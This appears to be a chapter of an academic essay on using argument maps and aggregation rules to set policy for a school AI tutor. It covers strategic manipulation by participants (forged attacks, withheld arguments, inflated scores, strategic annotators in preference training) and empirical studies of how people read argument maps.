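Botan, Novaro and Endriss assume that people want to disagree with the result on as few questions as possible. They find that independent and monotonic rules then resist lies by pairs as well as by individuals, so a conspiracy needs at least three people. If two conspirators agree on a question, they can't gain by lying about it, and if they disagree, one loses whatever the other gains. Three people, however, can gain by trading votes. Suppose five people all submit P→R. Three of them each believe a different two of the replies S, L and E, and the other two believe none. Each reply gets two votes out of five and fails. If the three conspirators all vote for all three replies, every reply passes, and each conspirator gets the two replies they believe and one they don't.

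### Forged attacks

Nomination keeps every attack that anyone submits, so it preserved the stakeholders' replies and accepted R. But suppose one more participant submits E→R, perhaps arguing that a bare flag is worse than no report because the teacher can't see what the pupil asked. Nothing attacks E, so R is rejected. Even if 999 other people think this attack is absurd, they can't vote it down.

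They could submit attacks on E in return, but under grounded semantics a single participant can always block R by submitting an attack on it from every other argument. If any of those arguments has no attackers, it is accepted and defeats R. If every argument has an attacker, the grounded extension is empty and R is undecided. Nomination therefore gives every participant a veto over every argument, as long as the map contains at least two arguments.

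A higher quota makes forgery harder but also drops honest replies. If 300 parents all submit P→R and each of the three replies has 100 supporters, a quota above 100 drops all three replies.

| Quota | Do the replies survive? | People needed to insert an attack that nobody believes | People who must withhold P→R to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | yes | 100 | 201 |
| 151 | no | 151 | 150 |
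| 300 | no | 300 | 1 |

If the quota is low enough to keep the replies, 100 organised parents can insert E→R. If there were ten equally popular replies instead of three, 30 parents would be enough. Manipulation therefore takes fewer people when honest participants give more varied reasons, because the quota must be lower to keep each reason.

Giving up independence doesn't solve the problem. Chen and Endriss's preservation theorems apply to the maps that people submit, so a rule can protect a unanimous opinion only if people reveal it. The school could require the merged map to accept anything that every participant accepts. But a parent who finds R defensible and still doesn't want it can leave out E→P. The parent's map then rejects R, the requirement no longer applies, and the majority's map rejects R as before.

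### Hidden arguments

People can also manipulate a debate by withholding arguments. In *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, Rahwan and Larson (2008) studied this using mechanism design, the part of economics about designing rules under which self-interested people do best by being honest. In their model, the attacks between arguments are fixed, but each person knows only some of the arguments. Everyone submits as many of their own as they like, and the mechanism computes the grounded extension of all the arguments submitted. An outside verifier catches anyone who invents an argument, so people can only be dishonest by withholding arguments they know.

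A participant can gain by withholding an argument, even on a small map. Suppose C attacks S, S attacks P and P attacks R. The supplier wants R and knows that pupils cannot refuse to use the tutor, which is argument C. If the supplier mentions C, then C defeats S, so P stands and defeats R. If it withholds C, S defeats P and the school adopts R.

Rahwan and Larson assume that people want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. They prove that honesty is always the best strategy if no one holds two arguments of which one attacks the other, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. They also claim the converse, that honesty is always the best strategy only under this condition, but this is false. If there are only two arguments, one attacks the other, and the same person holds both, the condition fails, yet submitting both gets one accepted and hiding either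 can do no better. Their proof of the converse gives a single argument map on which hiding an argument helps, which isn't enough to establish a general rule.

In real disputes, people more often care about one particular argument. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé call this a person's *focal* argument in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. A person never gains by hiding arguments if none of their own arguments attacks the focal one, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. The supplier does not meet this condition because C is three attacks away from R.

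The same paper also considers a setting with no verifier, where people can invent arguments. Honesty is guaranteed there under the further condition that no argument a person lacks defends the focal one through a chain with an even number of attacks. A consultation will rarely meet this condition. Anyone who wants R but does not believe L could gain by claiming to believe it. A verifier could check whether reports contain conversation text, but not whether a parent sincerely thinks that advance notice answers a privacy objection.

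Concealing an argument works only if everyone who knows it keeps quiet. If a single pupil mentions C, the supplier gains nothing by withholding it. Wide participation therefore protects well against hidden arguments, but it also lets in more people who might forge attacks.

*Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, takes up the same question. If a group accepts only the arguments that all preferred extensions share, an opponent can easily block a rule. When S defeats P, R passes. But if an opponent adds the counterattack P→S, this creates a second preferred extension that excludes R, so the rule is blocked even though the opponent hasn't won the argument.

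### When a lie helps everyone

The sceptical, credulous and super-credulous operators combine labellings without contradicting any member. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) tests how well they resist manipulation. It assumes that people like their own labelling best and prefer others that are closer to it. The paper measures closeness in eight ways. Some measures count disagreements with the person's own labelling, while others treat one result as closer than another only if its disagreements are a subset of the other's. The measures also differ on whether "undecided" is as far from "in" as "out" is, or halfway between them.

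| | Sceptical | Credulous and super-credulous |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal? | Under all eight measures | Only when people compare sets |
| Strategy-proof? | Only when people compare sets and "undecided" is halfway | Never |
| Can a lie hurt other participants? | No | Yes |

A result is Pareto optimal if no permitted alternative would be better for one participant without being worse for another. For the sceptical operator, the permitted alternatives are the admissible labellings that contain only what every participant asserts. For the other two operators, the alternatives only have to avoid contradicting any participant.

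Awad and colleagues call a lie benevolent if it helps at least one other person and harms nobody. The earlier example of floating acceptance allows such a lie. Two people accept R but answer P with contradictory claims about consent, so the sceptical operator leaves all four arguments undecided. If one of them pretends to share the other's view, the group rejects P and accepts R. The liar then disagrees with the group on two arguments instead of four, and the other person disagrees on none. But if "undecided" counts as halfway between accepted and rejected, being contradicted on two arguments is as bad as having four left undecided, so the liar no longer gains from lying.

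Under the credulous operator, lies can be hostile. Suppose the teacher accepts S and R and rejects P, where S and P attack each other and P attacks R. The parent has no view and would prefer that the group had none either. If the parent is honest, the group adopts the teacher's labels. If the parent claims to accept P and reject S and R, the contradictions leave everything undecided, as the parent wanted. The sceptical operator avoids hostile lies by settling very little, which is a serious drawback for a group that needs a rule.

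### Inflated scores and invented people

People have more to misreport when they supply numbers. In the earlier example, R starts at 0.5, G supports it at 0.8, and P and M attack it at 0.6 and 0.3. The two formulas respond to manipulation as follows.

| Manipulation | R under DF-QuAD | R under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.495 |
| G raised to 1 | 0.64 | 0.505 |
| G submitted five times in different words | 0.64 | 0.95 |
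| P raised to 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| P submitted five times in different words | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Under DF-QuAD, a participant can gain as much by exaggerating one argument's score as by submitting any number of copies of it. Quadratic energy dampens small exaggerations, but repeating an argument can increase its influence almost without limit. Cavatorta and Rago chose quadratic energy partly because it is strictly monotonic, meaning that extra support always counts, but this also means that an extra copy always helps. They acknowledge that their merged frameworks may contain duplicates and suggest merging similar arguments.

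They assume that people report their opinions truthfully, and name exaggerated strengths and hidden compromises as ways to cheat. A hidden compromise is a concession that someone leaves out. Suppose the teacher favours R and the parent opposes it. Each position starts at 0.5 and has a reason of strength 0.8 behind it and a concession of strength 0.5 against it. The parent's concession might be that teachers will catch cheating. With quadratic energy, the energy of each position is E = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a strength of

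0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3² / (1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.54.

The two positions balance, and R stays at 0.5. If the parent keeps quiet about cheating, E is 0.8, the parent's position rises to 0.70, and R falls to 0.49. If the school adopts only rules that score at least 0.5, the parent gets R rejected by being less candid than the teacher. People will soon stop conceding points if doing so hurts their case, and the consultation will lose some of the most useful information it can collect.

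Fake participants can have a larger effect. Suppose two teachers support R with strength 0.8 each and three parents oppose it with strength 0.6 each. Then E = 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, and R scores 0.48. Adding one fake teacher who also supports R at 0.8 raises E to 0.6 and R's score to 0.63. Fake participants can also distort ordinary votes, so organisers must check identities whichever method they use. Organisers can limit exaggeration by replacing self-reported scores with votes. Under Rago and Toni's voting formula, one person out of ten can move an argument's base score by at most 0.1.

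### Control of the wording

All these theorems take the list of arguments as given, but the person who writes the list can decide the result without changing any votes. Suppose an organiser who wants R offers the stakeholders a single reply to the privacy objection: "the school has taken reasonable steps to protect pupils". The teacher, the parent and the pupil can all accept it, so it survives a majority vote and R passes. An organiser who opposes R can instead list S, L and E separately, which describes the stakeholders' opinions just as fairly, but each argument then gets one vote and fails.

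Voting has a similar problem, since withdrawing W changed the Borda winner among the parents. With an argument map, participants can at least see the wording and object to it. The school should let them ask to split or combine arguments, and it should compute the result both ways. If the verdicts differ, it should say so and ask the participants to choose the wording.

### Strategic annotators

The parents who lied about N in the Borda count could manipulate a chatbot's training in the same way, because under the assumptions described earlier, preference training also ranks answers by Borda count. If 21 of every 100 annotators choose W over N even though they prefer N, the model gives the highest reward to R instead of N.

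*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that even one strategic annotator can cause an arbitrarily large loss of overall welfare under existing training methods. It also proves that in the worst case any strategy-proof method does k times worse than the best possible policy, where k is the number of annotators. The paper's method relies on medians, which one extreme annotator can't move far, and is approximately strategy-proof under certain conditions on the data.

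Stakeholders usually have more reason to lie than paid annotators, because they have to live with the result. A false attack on an argument map is easier to spot than a false click among thousands, because it has a text and an author, and other people can challenge it. But a single false attack can reverse a verdict, whereas the lie about N works only if a fifth of the parents tell it.

### Does difficulty protect anyone?

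Since no interesting voting rule is strategy-proof, researchers have looked for rules that make a successful lie hard to find. For some rules, finding one is NP-hard. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) proves a similar result for deciding what to say next in a debate where two sides take turns.

This is weak protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and small ones can still be easy. With five arguments, a participant has only about a million maps to choose from. A participant who guesses what the others will submit can try them all on an ordinary computer in well under a minute. Someone who knows 20 arguments has about a million ways to hide some of them, and searching those is no harder. Until recently, few parents would have known how to write such a program, but now an AI agent can write and run it for anyone who asks.

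Not knowing what other people will submit is a better barrier to manipulation. The parent who rescued R had to know that the pupil would submit S→P. Collecting all the maps before publishing any of them therefore helps, though less than it used to, since language models can estimate public opinion about as well as a small survey. But people who can't see one another's arguments can't answer them, so the school could let everyone discuss the arguments openly and then collect the final maps in private.

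The organisers can run the same search before announcing a verdict, looking for the smallest change in the submissions that would reverse it. When majority voting rejected R, any one of the three stakeholders could have reversed the result by adding a single arrow, so the school should have gone back to them before dropping the rule. Finding the smallest change may be hard on a large map, but finding any small change that reverses the verdict is enough to show that it is fragile.

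## Are the results easier to understand and closer to people's views than a vote?

A method can be transparent in three separate ways: people can follow its procedure well enough to repeat it, trace its result to reasons, or contest a step and have the result recomputed. Anyone can follow a show of hands on the reporting rule R, but the result comes without reasons, and a parent on the losing side can contest only the count. In theory, argument maps make it easier to trace a result to reasons and to contest the steps behind it. There have been few experiments with real people, and their results are mixed.

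### A tree and a count

Suppose two of three stakeholders want R, and their shared map contains two objections to it, P and M. S, L and E all attack P, T attacks M, and C (pupils cannot refuse to use the tutor) attacks S. If the school publishes a vote count, parents read "2 for, 1 against". It could instead publish a *dispute tree*:

- R: the tutor should tell the teacher when a pupil asks it to write graded work.
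  - Objection P: reporting breaks pupils' privacy.
    - Reply L: the school is entitled to check graded work.
  - Objection M: the tutor will mistake ordinary practice for graded work.
    - Reply T: teachers tag graded work in advance.

The tree must list every objection on the map to R and to each reply, but it needs only one reply to each objection. If every branch ends in a reply that nobody has attacked, as here, R belongs to the grounded extension. A parent can check this without knowing what a grounded extension is.

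The parent may also wrongly conclude that a good answer to L would defeat R, when the school could simply use E instead. There are two trees for R, and with five objections and three sound replies to each there would be 3⁵ = 243. Whoever chooses which tree to show decides the official reason for R, and a parent who accepts R only because of E may resent reading that the school is entitled to check. The school should therefore list every sound reply under each objection, with the number of people who support that reply beside it.

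Trees also grow quickly. If every claim drew three objections and every objection one reply, four rounds would produce 120 objections and 120 replies. With numerical methods, a tree doesn't show why a result depends on the formula, as when R passed under DF-QuAD but failed under quadratic energy in the earlier example. To follow that, a parent needs to work through the calculations and have some reason to prefer one formula to the other. A vote is much easier to follow than a large tree or a numerical method.

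### Contesting a step

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) lists dispute trees among the explanations that argumentation can provide. It argues that people can contest an AI system only if there is an explanation, grounds for the challenge, a way for the two sides to interact, and a way to fix any problems the challenge exposes. In its example, a program refuses loans to people without continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who learns only that a career break counted against her has little basis for an objection. If she can see the rule, she can object that it penalises parental leave, and the bank can add an exception.

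At the school, a pupil reported by the tutor could contest the report itself, the reasoning behind it (say, that the tutor mistook a practice essay for graded work) or the rule R. To contest R, the pupil needs to know why the stakeholders adopted it, which a vote count would not show.

Leofante and colleagues call argumentation "ideally and uniquely suited" to all this. "Uniquely" seems too strong, because the loan program in their own example consists of three if-then rules, which an applicant can challenge and a bank can amend without an argument map or a semantics for evaluating it. A map has the advantage of keeping the objection, the reply and the new result in one record. Leofante and colleagues leave the evidence for their position to future work and expect complete systems to take considerable engineering.

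A more recent proposal is *evaluative AI*, in which the system shows the user the evidence for and against several competing options instead of recommending one. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such systems on quantitative frameworks, partly because people who receive a single recommendation tend either to rely on it too much or to dismiss it. In its medical example, antivirals and antibiotics each score 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add evidence, and the ranking updates. A school could present R, W and N in the same way.

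Such a system can also work out what would have changed the result. Under quadratic energy, R would have passed the 0.5 mark if the score of P had been just under 0.5 instead of 0.6. A parent can see from this how narrow the decision was, but the supplier can also see exactly how much to skew its scores next time. Even without manipulation, a ranking that small changes can reverse is a poor basis for a rule. In a position paper that sets out a research agenda, Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing formulas keep rankings stable.

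A computer can recompute the result quickly, but someone still has to decide whether to remove the contested arrow from the map and whether one objector may keep reopening the question. The school would therefore need a rule for appeals, just as it would after a vote.

### Do people reason as the theory predicts?

A dispute tree works as an explanation only if its readers agree that answering an objection makes the original claim acceptable again. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* with 20 people approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one problem, the original argument is that Mary has a large phone bill because she does not limit her phone use. The objection is that she has a speech disorder and therefore does limit it, and the reply is that she is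 a singer and therefore has no such disorder. Participants rated conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Their average confidence was 5.9 when they saw the argument alone, 4.0 when they also saw the objection, and 5.2 when they saw the reply too.

The reply restored a little under two thirds of the lost confidence, whereas the labelling procedure would restore all of it. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that the recovery was partial because one objection prompts people to think of others. A simpler explanation is that the replies left the objections in doubt without defeating them. In the paper's preliminary check, 18 other people rated the objections' conclusions at 5.1 before the reply and 4.1 after it, on a scale where 4 means "as false as true". If so, a partial recovery is reasonable.

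A second experiment, with 47 people, included pairs of replies that contradicted each other, like the two earlier claims about pupils' consent. Confidence recovered about as much as it did with a single reply. This supports preferred semantics over grounded semantics, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of persuasive machines to avoid discussions that may raise an objection, even one the machine can answer. A dispute tree shows every objection. If their finding holds for AI rules, parents who read the full reasoning for R may trust R less than parents who read only the vote count. A school that wants informed agreement should probably accept that loss of trust.

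A much larger study gave worse results for the theory. Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, showed 1,048 people in Britain and the United States three short arguments and asked them to rate the strength of each from 1 to 5. In one version, the claim was that it would not rain today, the objection was that there were clouds, and the reply was that clouds of that type do not produce rain. According to the theory, the reply should be at least as strong as the claim, and the claim should be stronger than the objection. Across the four groups, only 10% to 17% of participants gave ratings that fit this pattern. Of the 125 possible combinations of three ratings, 20 fit it, so random ratings would fit it 16% of the time.

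Participants did better at recognising that an argument without attackers is stronger than those with attackers. Between 44% and 70% rated the arguments this way, compared with 24% for random clicking. They apparently saw that the unanswered reply was strong but did not credit the claim it defended. The wording of the question may partly explain this. "It's not going to rain today" is a bare assertion, so someone might believe it and still call it a weak argument. Rahwan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about the conclusion.

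Some participants also saw the three arguments drawn as a graph, but this made no significant difference. That was a surprise, because three of the researchers had earlier found large benefits from graphs in *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022). They gave 16 tasks to 98 students in Belgrade, either as text alone or with a graph. The table shows how often the students' ratings agreed with five principles from the theory.

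| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| An argument without attackers outranks those with attackers | 47% | 73% |
| An argument without attackers gets the top score | 39% | 57% |
| Adding unconnected arguments does not change a ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Arguments in matching positions in one debate get equal scores | 72% | 91% |
| Two debates with the same structure get the same ranking | 25% | 64% |

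The students had a short tutorial and practice questions before they began. The online participants spent an average of 100 seconds on the whole study, and Petrović and colleagues conclude that people may need instruction before a graph helps them. A school that publishes a map should therefore set aside time to explain it. It should also keep the map small. Vesic and colleagues used at most four arguments in each task because non-experts find large graphs difficult, so we can't generalize from their results to a map with fifty arguments.

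Students' agreement with the theory also doesn't show that they understood the debate. The last principle in the table requires people to ignore what the arguments are about. If a privacy objection and a complaint about the tutor's colour scheme occupy the same position on two maps, they must get the same rank. The graph may have helped the students see the structure of a debate, or it may have led them to rate the picture instead of the arguments. If it did the latter, using graphs in a consultation would make it seem clearer but less faithful to people's views.

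### Five people on ArgSolve

Dickie built ArgSolve, a debate platform where a group can propose arguments and the attacks and supports between them. ArgSolve merges the proposed links by a quota or an oligarchic rule, then computes the extensions. Five people with no experience of formal logic used it to debate for ten minutes whether remote work is more productive than in-person work, and then gave interviews.

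All five participants said that the merged map represented their views fairly. They liked having a record of the debate and found it easier to keep track of arguments than on social media. They did not really understand the extensions, hardly used them, and did not consider them when making decisions. One was frustrated that a single unanswered attack could defeat an argument no matter how many other arguments supported it. Long texts cluttered the map. Several people found the process slow, but one felt under pressure to submit arguments quickly.

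Dickie concludes that ArgSolve improves on conversational debate in expressiveness, comprehension and perceived fairness, but has problems with accessibility and usability. The claim about expressiveness comes from Dickie's argument, not the user test. If two religions oppose euthanasia for contradictory reasons, ArgSolve shows two positions, whereas Dickie argues that the pro-and-con tree on the debate site Kialo cannot distinguish them. The claims about comprehension and fairness rest on the impressions of five people in a student project that its own author evaluated. No comparison group held the same debate in another way.

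The group could have merged its links under other rules, but it used a strict majority throughout because its members thought majority rule was fair by definition. So they trusted the vote inside the method and liked the map, but they ignored the semantics, without which ArgSolve is close to an ordinary vote with a good diagram.

### Three places to lose a view

A stakeholder's opinion becomes part of a specification in three steps. Somebody turns the opinion into an argument map, a procedure merges that map with others, and a drafter turns the merged map into a written rule. Each step can distort the opinion, and a vote has its own version of each step.

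#### From a person to a map

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked 69 people to read dialogues about flu vaccination and mark how the statements were related. Eleven people did both dialogues, which gave 40 responses for each. The first dialogue had five stages. At each stage, half or fewer of the respondents marked all the attacks that the researchers had intended, and at the last stage only 30% did. Seven of the 40 marked them all at every stage.

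The first stage contained only two statements. One was that hospital staff do not need flu shots, and the other was that shots would be good for them because they are exposed to the virus a lot. Eighteen people marked the second as a reason against the first, and another eighteen marked it as a reason for the first. Polberg and Hunter attribute this split to initial confusion about the task. From then on, most people marked the second as a reason against the first. The participants were fairly careful readers, since the researchers had kept only about half of the entries after testing language, attention and comprehension.

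People nearly always saw that statements were connected, even when they got the direction wrong. They also saw support between statements where the theory could not explain it as one argument defending another, and they relied on personal knowledge that they did not always disclose. Polberg and Hunter take this as evidence for frameworks with support relations and for methods that treat each person's map as uncertain. In a consultation, a parent may therefore be persuaded by a reason that is not on their map. Extracting arguments from text introduces further mistakes.

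A ballot on R records no reasons, but it rarely records a yes as a no. The school can easily ask each participant for both a verdict on R and a map, and it should do so and follow up when the two disagree, much as Rago and Toni's polls do to find missing objections.

#### From several maps to one

A majority vote on R always gives the verdict that most people hold. Merging maps does not guarantee this, and in the earlier example it rejected a rule that all three stakeholders wanted. However, a vote leaves out the connections between questions, which is how a group ends up with the discursive dilemma.

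A group that votes on labels can follow the majority or, as under Caminada and Pigozzi's operators, stay undecided to avoid contradicting any member. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2017), Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 400 Americans which of the two a committee of ten should do. In one case, an expert advises the government to stock up on flu medicine. Journalists claim that the expert has a financial interest in it, and the expert's employer denies this. Six members believe the employer and four believe the journalists.

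In 64% of answers, participants wanted the committee to follow the majority instead of declaring itself undecided and postponing the decision. Support for the majority was lower when the minority was four people instead of one, and when the decision would harm an individual, such as a footballer facing a ban (59%, compared with 68% for other decisions). Telling participants that every member would have to defend the decision, or would share the blame if it proved wrong, made no significant difference. This is a problem for Caminada and Pigozzi's main argument for their operators, which was that every member could defend the result.

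However, the participants were judging strangers' votes, and they might feel differently about defending a rule that affects their own children. The majority's labels also formed a coherent position in every case, so Awad and colleagues did not test whether people would tolerate an incoherent one.

#### From the map to a written rule

A vote gives the drafter the words on the ballot. These are what people approved, but they offer no guidance on cases that the words do not cover. A merged map also gives the drafter reasons, and different reasons call for different rules:

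- If R depends on L, the rule should cover graded work only, because L gives the school no right to check anything else.
- If R depends on E, the rule should forbid the tutor to send any conversation text.
- If R depends on S, the school has to keep telling pupils about the reports. That duty falls on the school, and no specification for the tutor can enforce it.

The semantics establishes that R is acceptable, but it doesn't determine which of these conditions to write down. Somebody has to choose, as staff did in the public-input exercises when they rewrote people's statements as instructions. With a map, participants can at least check each condition against the argument it came from.

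They can also test the draft on new cases. The school might describe a pupil who asks for a graded essay and then mentions being bullied, or one who wants help with last year's exam. Participants would say privately what the tutor should do, and the school would count how often their answers match the draft. This measures faithfulness more directly than anything computed from the map, and it works equally well for a rule that came from a vote. None of the experiments described above produced a written rule.

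### A fair comparison with voting

In none of these six studies did the same people settle one question by a vote and another with an argument map. Awad and colleagues came closest, but their participants judged ready-made votes and never saw a graph. A trial could fill the gap by having groups of about ten stakeholders settle three comparable rules for the tutor, each by a different method:

- a discussion followed by a vote;
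- a vote after everyone has read the arguments in a plain list;
- an argument map, merged by majority and evaluated under grounded semantics.

The organisers would randomly assign rules to methods and randomise the order. A map both shows people one another's reasons and computes a result from the arrows, and the plain list is included to separate these two effects. If the list does as well as the map, the benefit comes from reading the reasons, and the school doesn't need the arrows.

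The organisers could test whether people can follow a method by asking them to work out its result in a small example they haven't seen. They could test whether people can trace the result by asking why the rule passed and what would have changed the outcome. To test whether people can contest the result, they could plant an error, such as a miscounted ballot or an arrow that nobody submitted, and see how many groups find it and get it corrected. The new cases would measure faithfulness, and participants should answer them both before and after the discussion, since a good discussion changes some people's minds.

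Such a trial would need far more people than ArgSolve's five. If 60% of people can explain a result under one method and 70% under another, a trial with separate samples would need about 350 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having everyone use all three methods reduces that number, but people in the same group influence one another, which raises it. The organisers should also record the hours each method takes, because few parents will spend three evenings on one rule.
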